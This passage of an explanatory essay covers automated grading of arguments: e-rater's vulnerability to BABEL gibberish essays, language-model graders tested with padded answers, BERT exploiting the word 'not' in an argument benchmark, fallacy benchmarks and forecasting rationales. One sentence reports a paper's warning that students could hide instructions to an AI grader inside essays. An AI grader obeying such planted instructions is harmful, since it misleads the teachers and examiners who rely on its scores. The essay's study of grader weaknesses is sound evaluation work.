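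They then built a detector from the features that e-rater already computed: grammar, usage and mechanics errors, development, organisation, rarity of vocabulary, word length, sentence variety, correct use of prepositions and common word combinations, overall grammaticality, coherence, and, for one task, use of source material. The detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each essay. They trained it on 165,070 essays, a mixture of BABEL's and real students', and it correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set.

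BABEL produced this perfect result because it uses too many rare words. Cahill and colleagues compared each feature's values in BABEL essays and real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For rarity of vocabulary, it was 1.00 on all five tasks. The scoring formula had treated rarer words as better, even when they were rarer than in any real essay.

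e-rater's measure of coherence was much less useful. On the task that asks students to evaluate an argument, its statistic was only 0.22, so it could barely distinguish random nonsense from genuine criticism. The detector thus recognises BABEL mainly by its strange choice of words. The perfect result also comes from a random split of essays by one generator on the same 100 topics. It doesn't show how the detector would do against a generator with a more ordinary vocabulary.

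Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 real exam essays to check whether it would harm honest students. In their summary, they report that it flagged 76, but that figure covers only one task. Their results for all five tasks add up to 90, which is still only about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest score of 1, and given the remaining essay a 2. In a real exam, a flagged essay goes to another human, so the harm to honest students would be tiny.

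Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, and averages the similarity of every pair of words in the essay. This separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four tasks and less well on the fifth. But it is still a lexical detector, because the average covers all pairs and putting the words of a good essay in random order would not change its score.

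### Who was right

ETS was right that software can catch BABEL essays without harming honest students. But Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a student is unlikely to produce such text in an exam, so their detector solves a problem that hardly any exam has. They also say that real writing mixed with some nonsense would be harder to catch.

Perelman's main worry was always teaching. In 2017, he argued that if wordy essays with obscure vocabulary get high marks, teachers will teach students to write them. He published a further reply to ETS in 2020. According to Curmudgucation's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, by the retired teacher Peter Greene, Perelman made longer essays by generating two short ones from the same topic words and shuffling their sentences together. e-rater still gave these essays high scores. It rewarded length, the number and length of paragraphs, and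 rare words, all of which students can add without a generator.

How much they would gain is less clear. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, so a few fancy words don't help much. Length is harder to fake in an exam. BABEL's top-scoring essays had at least 896 words, while a typical GRE essay has about 500. To match that length in the 30 minutes allowed, a student would have to type 30 words a minute without stopping to think. BABEL's essays of more typical length scored 4.

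Memorising passages may be a better strategy. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater gave native Mandarin speakers, especially those from mainland China, higher marks than human raters did, in some cases by almost 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggested that coached students may have included memorised text, but did not establish this.

Perelman was right that e-rater's score does not measure whether an essay makes sense, but he probably overstated how easily an ordinary student could exploit this in an exam. The human rater is a safeguard against gibberish, because another human rates the essay if the first rater's score differs widely from e-rater's. But padding might earn a competent essay an extra point from e-rater without making the scores differ enough to trigger a check.

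### Why costless markers stop working

The dispute over BABEL illustrates a general problem. A marker of quality, such as a connective or a rare word, is informative only while it appears less often in weak arguments than in strong ones. If writers know about the marker and can add it without effort, those with weak arguments will add it too.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 essays are sound and 200 are flawed. Before anyone knows that the grader rewards "moreover", 70% of the sound essays and 20% of the flawed ones contain it. Then a coaching company finds out, and 95% of both groups use it. The last row is for a marker that is hard to fake, such as a correct calculation that supports the conclusion. Once people learn that the grader rewards it, its use rises to 95% among the sound essays, but only to 30% among the flawed ones.

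| | Sound essays with marker | Flawed essays with marker | Share sound, with marker | Share sound, without marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before authors know | 560 | 40 | 93% | 60% |
| After, costless marker | 760 | 190 | 80% | 80% |
| After, costly marker | 760 | 60 | 93% | 22% |

Once everyone knows about a marker that takes no effort to add, such as "moreover", an essay with it is as likely to be sound as one without it, a simple case of Goodhart's law. A marker that takes effort to add remains useful, and its absence becomes a stronger warning.

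A feature of an essay helps distinguish sound arguments from flawed ones only if it is harder to produce for a flawed argument. Anyone can type "some studies suggest". Naming a study that supports the claim is harder when there isn't one, but only if the grader looks it up. A lexical detector doesn't look up studies, so someone making a flawed argument can always include the words it counts.

Such scores can still be useful. Dennett could search for "surely" because the writers he read weren't trying to avoid it. A time limit also makes a long essay harder to write, and good English is hard for someone still learning the language. e-rater's features were informative partly because students had to write without help.

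In *AI-assisted Writing* (2026), Jiangang Hao, a research director at ETS, writes that features such as grammar and organisation often serve as indirect signs of reasoning, and that writers can now use AI to improve them with minimal effort. Hao says this matters most for unsupervised writing, since exam halls can keep the tools out.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect with ten language models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote 200 GRE essays, which e-rater scored alongside human raters who didn't know a machine had written them. For GPT-4o, the human average was 4.67 and e-rater's was 5.32. The gap was widest for the original Llama, a weak model by then, with a human average of 1.82 and an e-rater average of 4.04. Humans gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. These essays had ordinary vocabulary and came from a tool any student could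 use at home, so they are a better test of e-rater's weakness than BABEL's essays.

### Language models as graders

Language models can also do the grading. They can use the meaning of a sentence, so padding should be less effective against them. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026), Walsh and Ivan tested this on a grader for a test of skills such as teamwork and critical thinking. Models from the GPT-5 family look for signs of the relevant skill in each answer, and a regression formula converts what they find into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, altered 545 student answers and scored them again:

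| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase | 3.28 |
| Swap with an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Swap with an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding answers with the summary of the scenario made them 77% longer on average but left the score almost unchanged, and repeating an answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier neural grader that gave repeated answers an extra 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Off-topic answers also scored poorly, though those that showed the right skill still earned some credit.

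The stock phrase, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", did help a little, and any student can memorise it. Style had a small effect too, though a bigger one than the stock phrase. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels while keeping the meaning. The simplest versions averaged 2.89 and the most complex 3.22. The simplest versions were also shorter, so lost content may explain some of the difference.

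*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT tended to give research abstracts in a complex style higher scores than experts did. This correlation doesn't prove that rewriting an abstract in a more complex style would raise its score.

None of these studies gave BABEL essays to a current language model. The scores for off-topic answers suggest that nonsense would do badly, but an answer to the wrong question is still sensible prose. The answers in Walsh and Ivan's study also averaged only 54 words, so padding may affect scores differently in a full essay.

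Fluent essays that follow the marking scheme are probably harder for these graders to score correctly than nonsense. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote 20 Estonian school-leaving essays after being given a summary of the marking criteria. A GPT grader told to mark harshly gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the other one 26. It gave real students an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95. These figures come without human scores for the generated essays, so the essays may have been excellent, or they may just have displayed everything in the marking criteria.

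*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the models it tested can support human graders but can't yet replace them. It also warns that students could hide instructions to the model in their essays, a trick that would not have worked on e-rater.

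## Benchmarks for argument comprehension and fallacy detection

Essay graders score writing in general, and reasoning is only part of that. Researchers have also built tests of reasoning alone, in which a program has to pick the assumption that makes an argument work or name the fallacy in a text. A high score against a test's answer key doesn't prove that a program follows the arguments, because some programs have scored high without doing so.

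### Two warrants and the word "not"

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is about warrants, the usually unstated assumptions that connect reasons to claims. If someone says you should take an umbrella because it's raining, the warrant is that getting wet is bad.

Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, one that supports the claim and one that leads to the opposite conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The candidate warrants are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct, because people couldn't avoid Google by switching if every other search engine redirected to it.

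The dataset has 1,970 items. According to *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), 21 systems competed on it. Many hardly beat the 50% expected from guessing, and the best got 71.2%. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, later reached 77% in its best run. People with no training in the task averaged 79.8%.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious. The items depend on knowledge of the world, such as how redirects bear on a monopoly, and nobody had given BERT that knowledge. So they looked for words that give away the right warrant to a reader who ignores the argument. For each word, they counted the items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and calculated two figures:

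$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{items with the word in only one warrant}}{\text{all items}}$$

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{items where that warrant is the right one}}{\text{items with the word in only one warrant}}$$

With two options, a word is useful if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who picked the warrant with "not", and guessed when both or neither contained it, would get 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%.

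On the test items alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the same rule would barely beat guessing there. BERT must have used other cues as well. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not".

They then trained and tested BERT with parts of each item missing:

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
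| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

BERT's best run still got 71% when given only the warrants, which leave it no argument to understand. Niven and Kao point out that adding the reason gains four points and adding the claim gains two, which accounts for the remaining six points of BERT's 77% best score with the full argument. That calculation is rather loose, because it adds up differences between best runs, and the median scores fall when BERT gets a reason or a claim along with the warrants.

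Their second experiment is more convincing. They copied every item, negated the claim in the copy, and switched the right answer. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every pair of warrants appears twice, and each warrant is right once, so a program that uses only the warrants gets exactly 50%. On this dataset all the models fell to chance. BERT averaged 50% and reached 53% at best.

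BERT had been trained on the original items, where the cues worked, so its failure shows only what it learned from those items, not the limit of what it could learn. Niven and Kao mention that BERT did beat chance when it was also trained on negated items, which they attribute to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

Later in 2019, *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* included the original and mirrored versions as separate tests in a benchmark of common sense, so it is easy to see whether a model depends on the cues. BERT's failure is weak evidence about current models, which reason far better. But a high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the items have been public for years and the model may have seen the answers in training.

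### Emotional wording

Fallacy benchmarks test flaw detection directly. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) built one of them, *MAFALDA*, by merging four earlier collections and relabelling 200 of the texts by hand, spending about 12 minutes on each.

Their guidelines say that an appeal to emotion is not in itself a fallacy. "Think of the poor children!" isn't a fallacy, because it isn't an argument. It becomes part of a fallacy when a politician offers it as a reason to vote for them. Some arguments that appeal to fear are fine, such as that you should wear a mask on public transport during a pandemic because otherwise you could get infected.

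Sometimes the same sentence can be read as either a reasonable argument or a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One reader may take this as a sensible warning, while another, who believes that the virus doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces, sees an appeal to fear. The readers differ in what they believe about the virus, so analyzing the wording could not settle whether the sentence is fallacious.

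Both people and language models struggled particularly with emotional fallacies. Helwe and colleagues suggest this is because texts often express emotion without committing a fallacy. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5, the best model they tested, scored 0.63 at distinguishing fallacious passages from others, while random labels scored 0.44. Four volunteers averaged 0.75 on a sample of 20 texts. When the task also required naming the right fallacy, the volunteers scored only 0.19 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.14. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the human scores show how hard it is to agree on these labels, even though Helwe and colleagues accepted several labels for a passage when more than one was defensible.

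Helwe and colleagues ask only whether an argument is valid, so a text without a fallacy in this benchmark can still contain a flawed argument. For example, they accept "All Americans love Trump, and therefore Biden loves Trump" as non-fallacious, even though its premise is false.

### Patterns for naming fallacies

Many studies use a dataset called LOGIC, which has 2,449 short examples of 13 classes of fallacy, mostly from educational websites. *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tested three models of BERT's generation that were trained on LOGIC. Their F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.60 on LOGIC, but only 0.12 to 0.22 on arguments about climate change. Retrieving a similar labelled example for each new argument raised the best climate score to 0.27. The climate arguments were also harder, so the change of topic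 may not explain the whole drop.

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tried to capture what the examples of a fallacy have in common. One language model explained why each training example was fallacious. Another, o4-mini, turned the examples and explanations into three to six patterns per class, replacing the topic words with placeholders but keeping function words such as prepositions. One of the patterns is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." They then put the patterns into the prompts of six models and asked each model to classify new examples from LOGIC:

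| Model | Accuracy with fallacy names only | Accuracy with patterns |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5% | 68.5% |

The patterns helped every model more than the standard logical forms from a reference website did. But o4-mini did nearly as well, at 70.2%, when it was shown the most similar labelled example from each class instead of the patterns.

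Accuracy was about 22% lower for fallacies without a clear structure, such as red herrings and equivocation. This makes sense, because "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y" is only a red herring if Y is irrelevant to X. Recognising equivocation requires noticing that a word has changed meaning partway through an argument.

The patterns had mixed results on other datasets, although Papadopulos and colleagues conclude that they generalise well. On 105 Reddit comments, patterns from LOGIC raised o4-mini's accuracy from 82.8% to 84.7%, a difference of two comments. On 187 passages from US presidential debates, the same patterns lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 65.5%, though patterns extracted from other debate passages raised it to 74.1%.

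Showing the model similar labelled examples worked best on the debates, reaching 81.7%. Of the test passages, 62.5% are labelled "emotional language", and Papadopulos and colleagues suggest that similarly worded examples help especially with this class. If so, the model may succeed largely by matching emotional wording, which Helwe and colleagues wouldn't count as a fallacy on its own.

A more basic problem with LOGIC is that every example in it is a fallacy. A program only has to identify the type, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can recognize a sound argument.

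### Recognising a scheme without judging it

Other benchmarks include texts without fallacies. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that these texts are too easy. They rely on the philosopher Douglas Walton's idea of an argumentation scheme, a reusable pattern of everyday reasoning such as an appeal to expert opinion. Each scheme comes with critical questions. For expert opinion, these include whether the person is a genuine expert and whether the claim falls within their field. A fallacious argument uses a scheme but fails one of its critical questions.

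Here is an invented example, with the labels that a program would give if it could recognise schemes but not judge them:

| Argument | Reasonable? | Program's label |
|---|---|---|
| "The host of a breakfast show says our beach is losing sand, so it is." | No | Appeal to authority |
| "The geologist who surveys our beach says it is losing sand, so it is." | Yes | Appeal to authority |
| "We measured our beach at forty points, and nearly all have less sand than ten years ago, so it is losing sand." | Yes | Hasty generalisation |

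A benchmark exposes such a program only if it contains arguments like the geologist's. Two annotators went through 183 texts labelled as non-fallacious in four benchmarks, including MAFALDA, and found only three that correctly used a pattern of argument that one of the fallacies misuses. Many of the others weren't arguments at all. So a program can do well on these benchmarks by treating every appeal to authority as a fallacy.

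Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two new arguments for each fallacious one. One keeps the conclusion and uses the same scheme correctly, like the geologist argument. The other stays on the topic but uses a different scheme, like the argument from measurements. Gemini wrote both from scratch, so that a detector couldn't react to words left over from the fallacy. Human annotators checked samples and accepted 67 of 72 same-scheme arguments and 31 of 40 different-scheme arguments as valid.

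Singh and colleagues trained their main detector, ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, on a benchmark of news comments called CoCoLoFa. They also tested three general language models without extra training. Each had to pick one of eight fallacies or "none" without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of arguments that each detector flagged as fallacious.

| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own valid texts | New arguments, same scheme | New arguments, different scheme |
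|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 74.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | not reported |

ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of the different-scheme arguments with the fallacy that belongs to their scheme, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. So it recognised schemes very well, but it labelled correct uses of them as fallacies. Some of the different-scheme arguments were flawed, but even if ModernBERT classified all of those correctly, it must still have flagged about nine in ten of the valid ones.

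All three language models also gave the original fallacy's name to same-scheme arguments more often than to different-scheme ones. The gap was 31.0 percentage points for Sonnet 5, 45.6 for Haiku 4.5 and 25.5 for Qwen, compared with 40.9 for ModernBERT.

These gaps show that the models recognise schemes, but the models may also recognise fallacies. Testing this would require comparing how often each model flags the original fallacies with how often it flags the valid arguments that use the same scheme, and the comparison of detectors leaves out the rate for the original fallacies.

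The flag rates also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Singh and colleagues asked only for a yes or no on whether the argument commits a fallacy, the models flagged the same-scheme arguments *less* often than CoCoLoFa's own valid texts, by 7.7 points for Sonnet 5, 25.6 for Qwen and 33.2 for Haiku 4.5. Having to choose from a list of fallacy names seems to make a model more likely to match the argument to one of them. The paper's title therefore fairly describes ModernBERT but overstates the evidence for general language models, especially since these had no chance to reason before answering.

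The problem also looks smaller in arguments that people wrote. For the 2026 Touché competition, organisers collected 473 non-fallacious Reddit arguments that resemble particular fallacies. ModernBERT flagged about a quarter of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary valid Reddit texts and 42.9% of Gemini's same-scheme arguments on Reddit topics.

A program that recognises schemes could still be useful in the way Dennett's search for "surely" is. It can find the appeals to authority in a long document, and a reader can check whether the authorities are real experts.

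### Grading the structure of an argument

Another approach is to identify which statements support or attack others, and grade the result. Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, call a text good in this sense if its own reasons support its main claims and it answers any objections it raises.

The program MiDiQE first finds the claims and premises in an essay and the links of support and attack between them. It then rates the strength of each link. Finally, a logic program uses these ratings to calculate the probability that the main claims stand up, and the essay counts as good if that probability is above a threshold.

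To test MiDiQE on 402 student essays, Rocha and colleagues needed a correct score for each one. They calculated it from existing human ratings of the support for the main claim (S), the objection to it (O) and the reply to the objection (R), all on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the essay raises no objection} \\ S - O + R & \text{if the reply is weaker than the objection} \\ (S + O + R)/3 & \text{if the reply is at least as strong} \end{cases}$$

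A negative result counts as 0. In one example, an essay has support of 93, an objection of 80 and a reply of 40, so it scores 53. It counts as good with a threshold of 50 but bad with a threshold of 70.

This formula gives students a bad incentive. If the student deletes the objection along with the weak reply, the total score rises from 53 to 93. Improving the reply's score to 80 would raise the total only to 84. Students who knew the formula would usually score highest by mentioning no objections, though most teachers want them to address objections.

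Rocha and colleagues also tested MiDiQE on essays by an early version of ChatGPT. Two annotators had rated the essays for contradictions, repetition and irrelevant content. The table shows F1 scores averaged over good and bad essays, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50.

| Grader | Student essays | ChatGPT essays |
|---|---|---|
| MiDiQE, rating attacks only | 69.6 | 81.2 |
| MiDiQE, rating supports and attacks | 70.8 | 65.4 |
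| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4.0 | 35.1 | 62.1 |

On the student essays, MiDiQE did much better than either language model, though both models are now old. But the correct scores for the essays came from a formula with much the same logic as MiDiQE, and Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the test circular. With a threshold of 70, MiDiQE's scores fell to 54.3 and 57.1, close to the 54.8 of the best model they trained directly on the essays.

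Rocha and colleagues used the results on the ChatGPT essays to choose between the two versions of MiDiQE, so the essays were not the independent check they were supposed to be, and 81.2 is probably too optimistic. The version they rejected did worse than DeepSeek-R1.

The chosen version also assumes that every supporting reason is perfect. It passed an essay in favour of paid work for children because the essay dealt with the one objection it raised, although the annotators had judged the supporting reasons weak. This version has very little basis for marking down an essay that raises no objections.

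MiDiQE doesn't check facts either, so it can't detect a false premise. Of the 172 ChatGPT essays, 37 argued well for false claims, and Rocha and colleagues counted these as good in the test.

Building such a program also takes a lot of human work, because people have to mark the structure of hundreds of essays and rate the arguments in them. The parts that find claims and links use RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, so they may rely on cues such as "however", just as BERT relied on "not".

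Mistakes in those parts can change the grade. MiDiQE misclassified two unanswered objections as supporting reasons in an essay against fixed punishments for crimes, and so passed an essay that should have failed. But MiDiQE also produces a diagram of the links it found, where a teacher could see which two statements were misclassified.

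## Forecasters' written reasons checked against events

Most of the answer keys so far came from human raters and annotators. Forecasting tournaments offer an independent check. Participants estimate the probability of events such as a missile test or a change of government, and often add a few sentences of reasons. The outcome becomes known weeks or months later and doesn't depend on how convincing anyone found the reasons.

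A forecast's outcome is only indirect evidence about the reasoning behind it, since forecasters can be right by luck. Researchers therefore need many forecasts and a fair way to score them.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave a 5% chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before 1 October 2019, because no North Korean leader had been there since the partition of Korea. Kim didn't go, so the forecast scored 0.05², or 0.0025. If he had gone, it would have scored 0.95², or about 0.90. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

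If the true probability of an event is *p*, the average score for a forecast of *f* is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% has an average score of 0.09, and one who says 30% has an average of 0.13. But if the event happens, the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) score, 0.49 against 0.81, so a single outcome is weak evidence about who reasoned better.

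Some questions are also much easier than others, so researchers usually compare forecasters with other people who answered the same questions.

### Uncertain wording

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the written reasons of the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate forecasters in a sample of 2,284 from Good Judgment Open. The better forecasters wrote more sentences that a neural network classified as uncertain, and used more words that LIWC's dictionary lists as tentative. They also used less emotional language, wrote longer explanations, quoted sources more often and referred more to the past.

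A simple model trained on words and two-word phrases distinguished the top 500 forecasters from the bottom 500 with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model used slightly longer phrases, "it seems unlikely", "based on the" and a sentence starting with "However" counted in a forecaster's favour, while "it will be" and "there will be" counted against.

Zong and colleagues also tested whether wording could separate a person's better forecasts from their worse ones. They used 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share, and compared each error with the analyst's own average. The 4,000 most accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate, which was the opposite of the first result.

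Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that people are more often right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more tended to have smaller errors (rank correlation −0.24), but with only 19 analysts this could easily be chance. The difference in subject between geopolitics and company earnings may also explain part of the reversal.

An invented example shows how both findings could be true at once. Two analysts each write about a steady company and a volatile one:

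| | Sentences with hedges | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, steady company | 30% | 5% |
| Anna, volatile company | 50% | 15% |
| Ben, steady company | 10% | 15% |
| Ben, volatile company | 30% | 25% |

Anna hedges more than Ben and makes smaller errors, so more hedging suggests a better analyst. But both hedge more about the volatile company, where both make larger errors, so for either analyst more hedging suggests a less accurate forecast. Across all four notes the two effects cancel out, and the correlation between hedging and error is exactly zero. The extra hedges aren't flaws in the reasoning, since the volatile company is harder to predict and a good analyst should say so.

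### Comparison classes and "however"

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked for habits of thought that earlier research had linked to good judgement. One is using comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before. In response to a tournament question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which gives a starting point for estimating a probability.

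The researchers trained a word-based detector to find comparison classes, using 200 explanations, half of which contained a comparison class. The detector relied on words such as "year", "average", "last" and "between". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, making it a fair but far from perfect substitute for reading the explanations.

The researchers also used automated integrative complexity, a program that estimates how far a text acknowledges different perspectives and connects them. Scores run from 1, for one-sided reasoning, through 3, for at least two developed perspectives, to 7, for an explicit account of how the perspectives interact. The program gave 1.5 to an explanation that North Korea had fired missiles in May, wasn't afraid to test them, and would probably do so again. Another forecaster came closer to the kind of reasoning that scores high, arguing that North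 Korea might want to regain attention, as it had in 2017, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China, so a launch was possible but not very likely.

The program also gives two narrower scores. Dialectical complexity measures how much a text deals with conflicting views, which often involves words like "however". Elaborative complexity measures how much it adds reasons for the same view, with words like "moreover".

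An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and the average scores of their explanations in two samples. One was made up of paid online workers, and the other came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015.

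| | 485 online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 1,948 yearly records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words (LIWC) | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy in both samples, but the correlation for tentative words almost disappeared in the larger one. Training in probability made forecasters more accurate while reducing their use of tentative words. A grader built on the finding that good forecasters sound tentative would have been of little use in the Good Judgment Project.

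Even the two scores that held up partly measured length, since both correlated with word count at more than 0.70 among the online workers. They did predict accuracy better than length alone, for which the correlation was only 0.12.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

Four years later, a partly different team used a language model to study the Good Judgment data again. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 55,463 forecasts with written reasons on 368 yes-or-no questions. The team used only each forecaster's first explanation for a question and left out those under ten words. The explanations were short, with a median length of 35 words.

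The researchers described 60 patterns of reasoning in plain English and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. "Statistical Reasoning", for instance, means using past cases or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored every explanation 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, for absent, partly present or clearly present. Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

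The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and combined the rest into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives no weight to predictors that add little. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. They did the same with 122 features from older text tools, including LIWC, automated integrative complexity and the 2022 detector for comparison classes.

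They measured the accuracy of both individual forecasts and forecasters. They scored each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's, where the crowd's forecast was the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question. If the crowd says 20%, the forecaster says 10% and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. They scored each forecaster by averaging their standardised Brier scores over a season, and included only people who had explained forecasts on at least ten questions.

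Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each score accounts for:

| | Sixty patterns: r | Share of variation | Older tools: r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.19 | 3.6% | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| A forecaster's season | 0.51 | 26% | 0.39 | 15% |

If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random forecasts would be the more accurate one about 52% of the time with the older tools and about 56% with the patterns. For two random forecasters, the figures would be about 63% and 67%.

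Among the older tools' features, LIWC's count of negations such as "not" was the best single predictor of an individual forecast's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.03. This may be because tournament questions are often about dramatic events that don't happen. If so, the count reflects the type of question more than the forecaster's reasoning.

The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because its prompt included the question and the forecaster's probability as well as the reasons. The older tools measured only the text, so they couldn't judge whether the probability fit the reasons. That pattern, "Forecast and Rationale Align", had the largest positive weight, so some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from knowing the forecast.

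### Grading a person and grading an argument

The older tools account for 15% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters but only 0.4% of the variation between individual forecasts. Much of this gap arises because a forecaster's writing habits and skill persist, while luck and the peculiarities of each question largely cancel out when forecasts are averaged over a season.

Let *α* be the share of the variation in a text score that comes from people's lasting habits, *β* the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from their lasting skill, and *ρ* the correlation between those habits and that skill. If everything else is independent noise, the correlation between a person's average text score and average accuracy over *n* forecasts is

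$$r_n = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}}$$

If *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the correlation is 0.07 for one forecast and 0.40 for averages over 25 forecasts. These invented values give almost the same pair of correlations as the older tools. Yet in this example the text score only helps to identify the person, and contains no information about which of that person's forecasts are better.

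That could be enough for an organisation choosing whom to hire from many old explanations. It would be almost no help to an editor judging whether one argument is sound, and it would be unfair to the author to mark the argument down because people who write that way tend to be wrong.

Averaging may not be the whole explanation, because the season score also rewards people who update their forecasts as news comes in. The low correlations for single forecasts also don't prove that GPT-4o reads arguments badly, since luck limits how well anything can predict one result. Karvetski and colleagues checked this by training on one season and testing on the next. The accuracy of single forecasts correlated on average at 0.13 with the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season and at 0.16 with the patterns. For a forecaster's whole season, the correlations were 0.70 with previous accuracy and 0.55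 with the patterns.

The patterns predict a single forecast's accuracy about as well as any available measure, but this doesn't show that they can grade a single argument well. Outcomes are too noisy to settle whether they can. Testing this directly would require experts to judge the premises and inferences in each explanation.

### Bad reasons are easier to spot than excellent ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by score into nine equal groups. On average, forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd's by 0.13 Brier points, and those in the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. The score can therefore identify some poor forecasts, but it is little help in finding the best of the others.

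Choosing the explanations with the highest scores did little to improve a group's median forecast, probably because most bad forecasts already have little effect on a median. Choosing forecasters with high average scores worked better.

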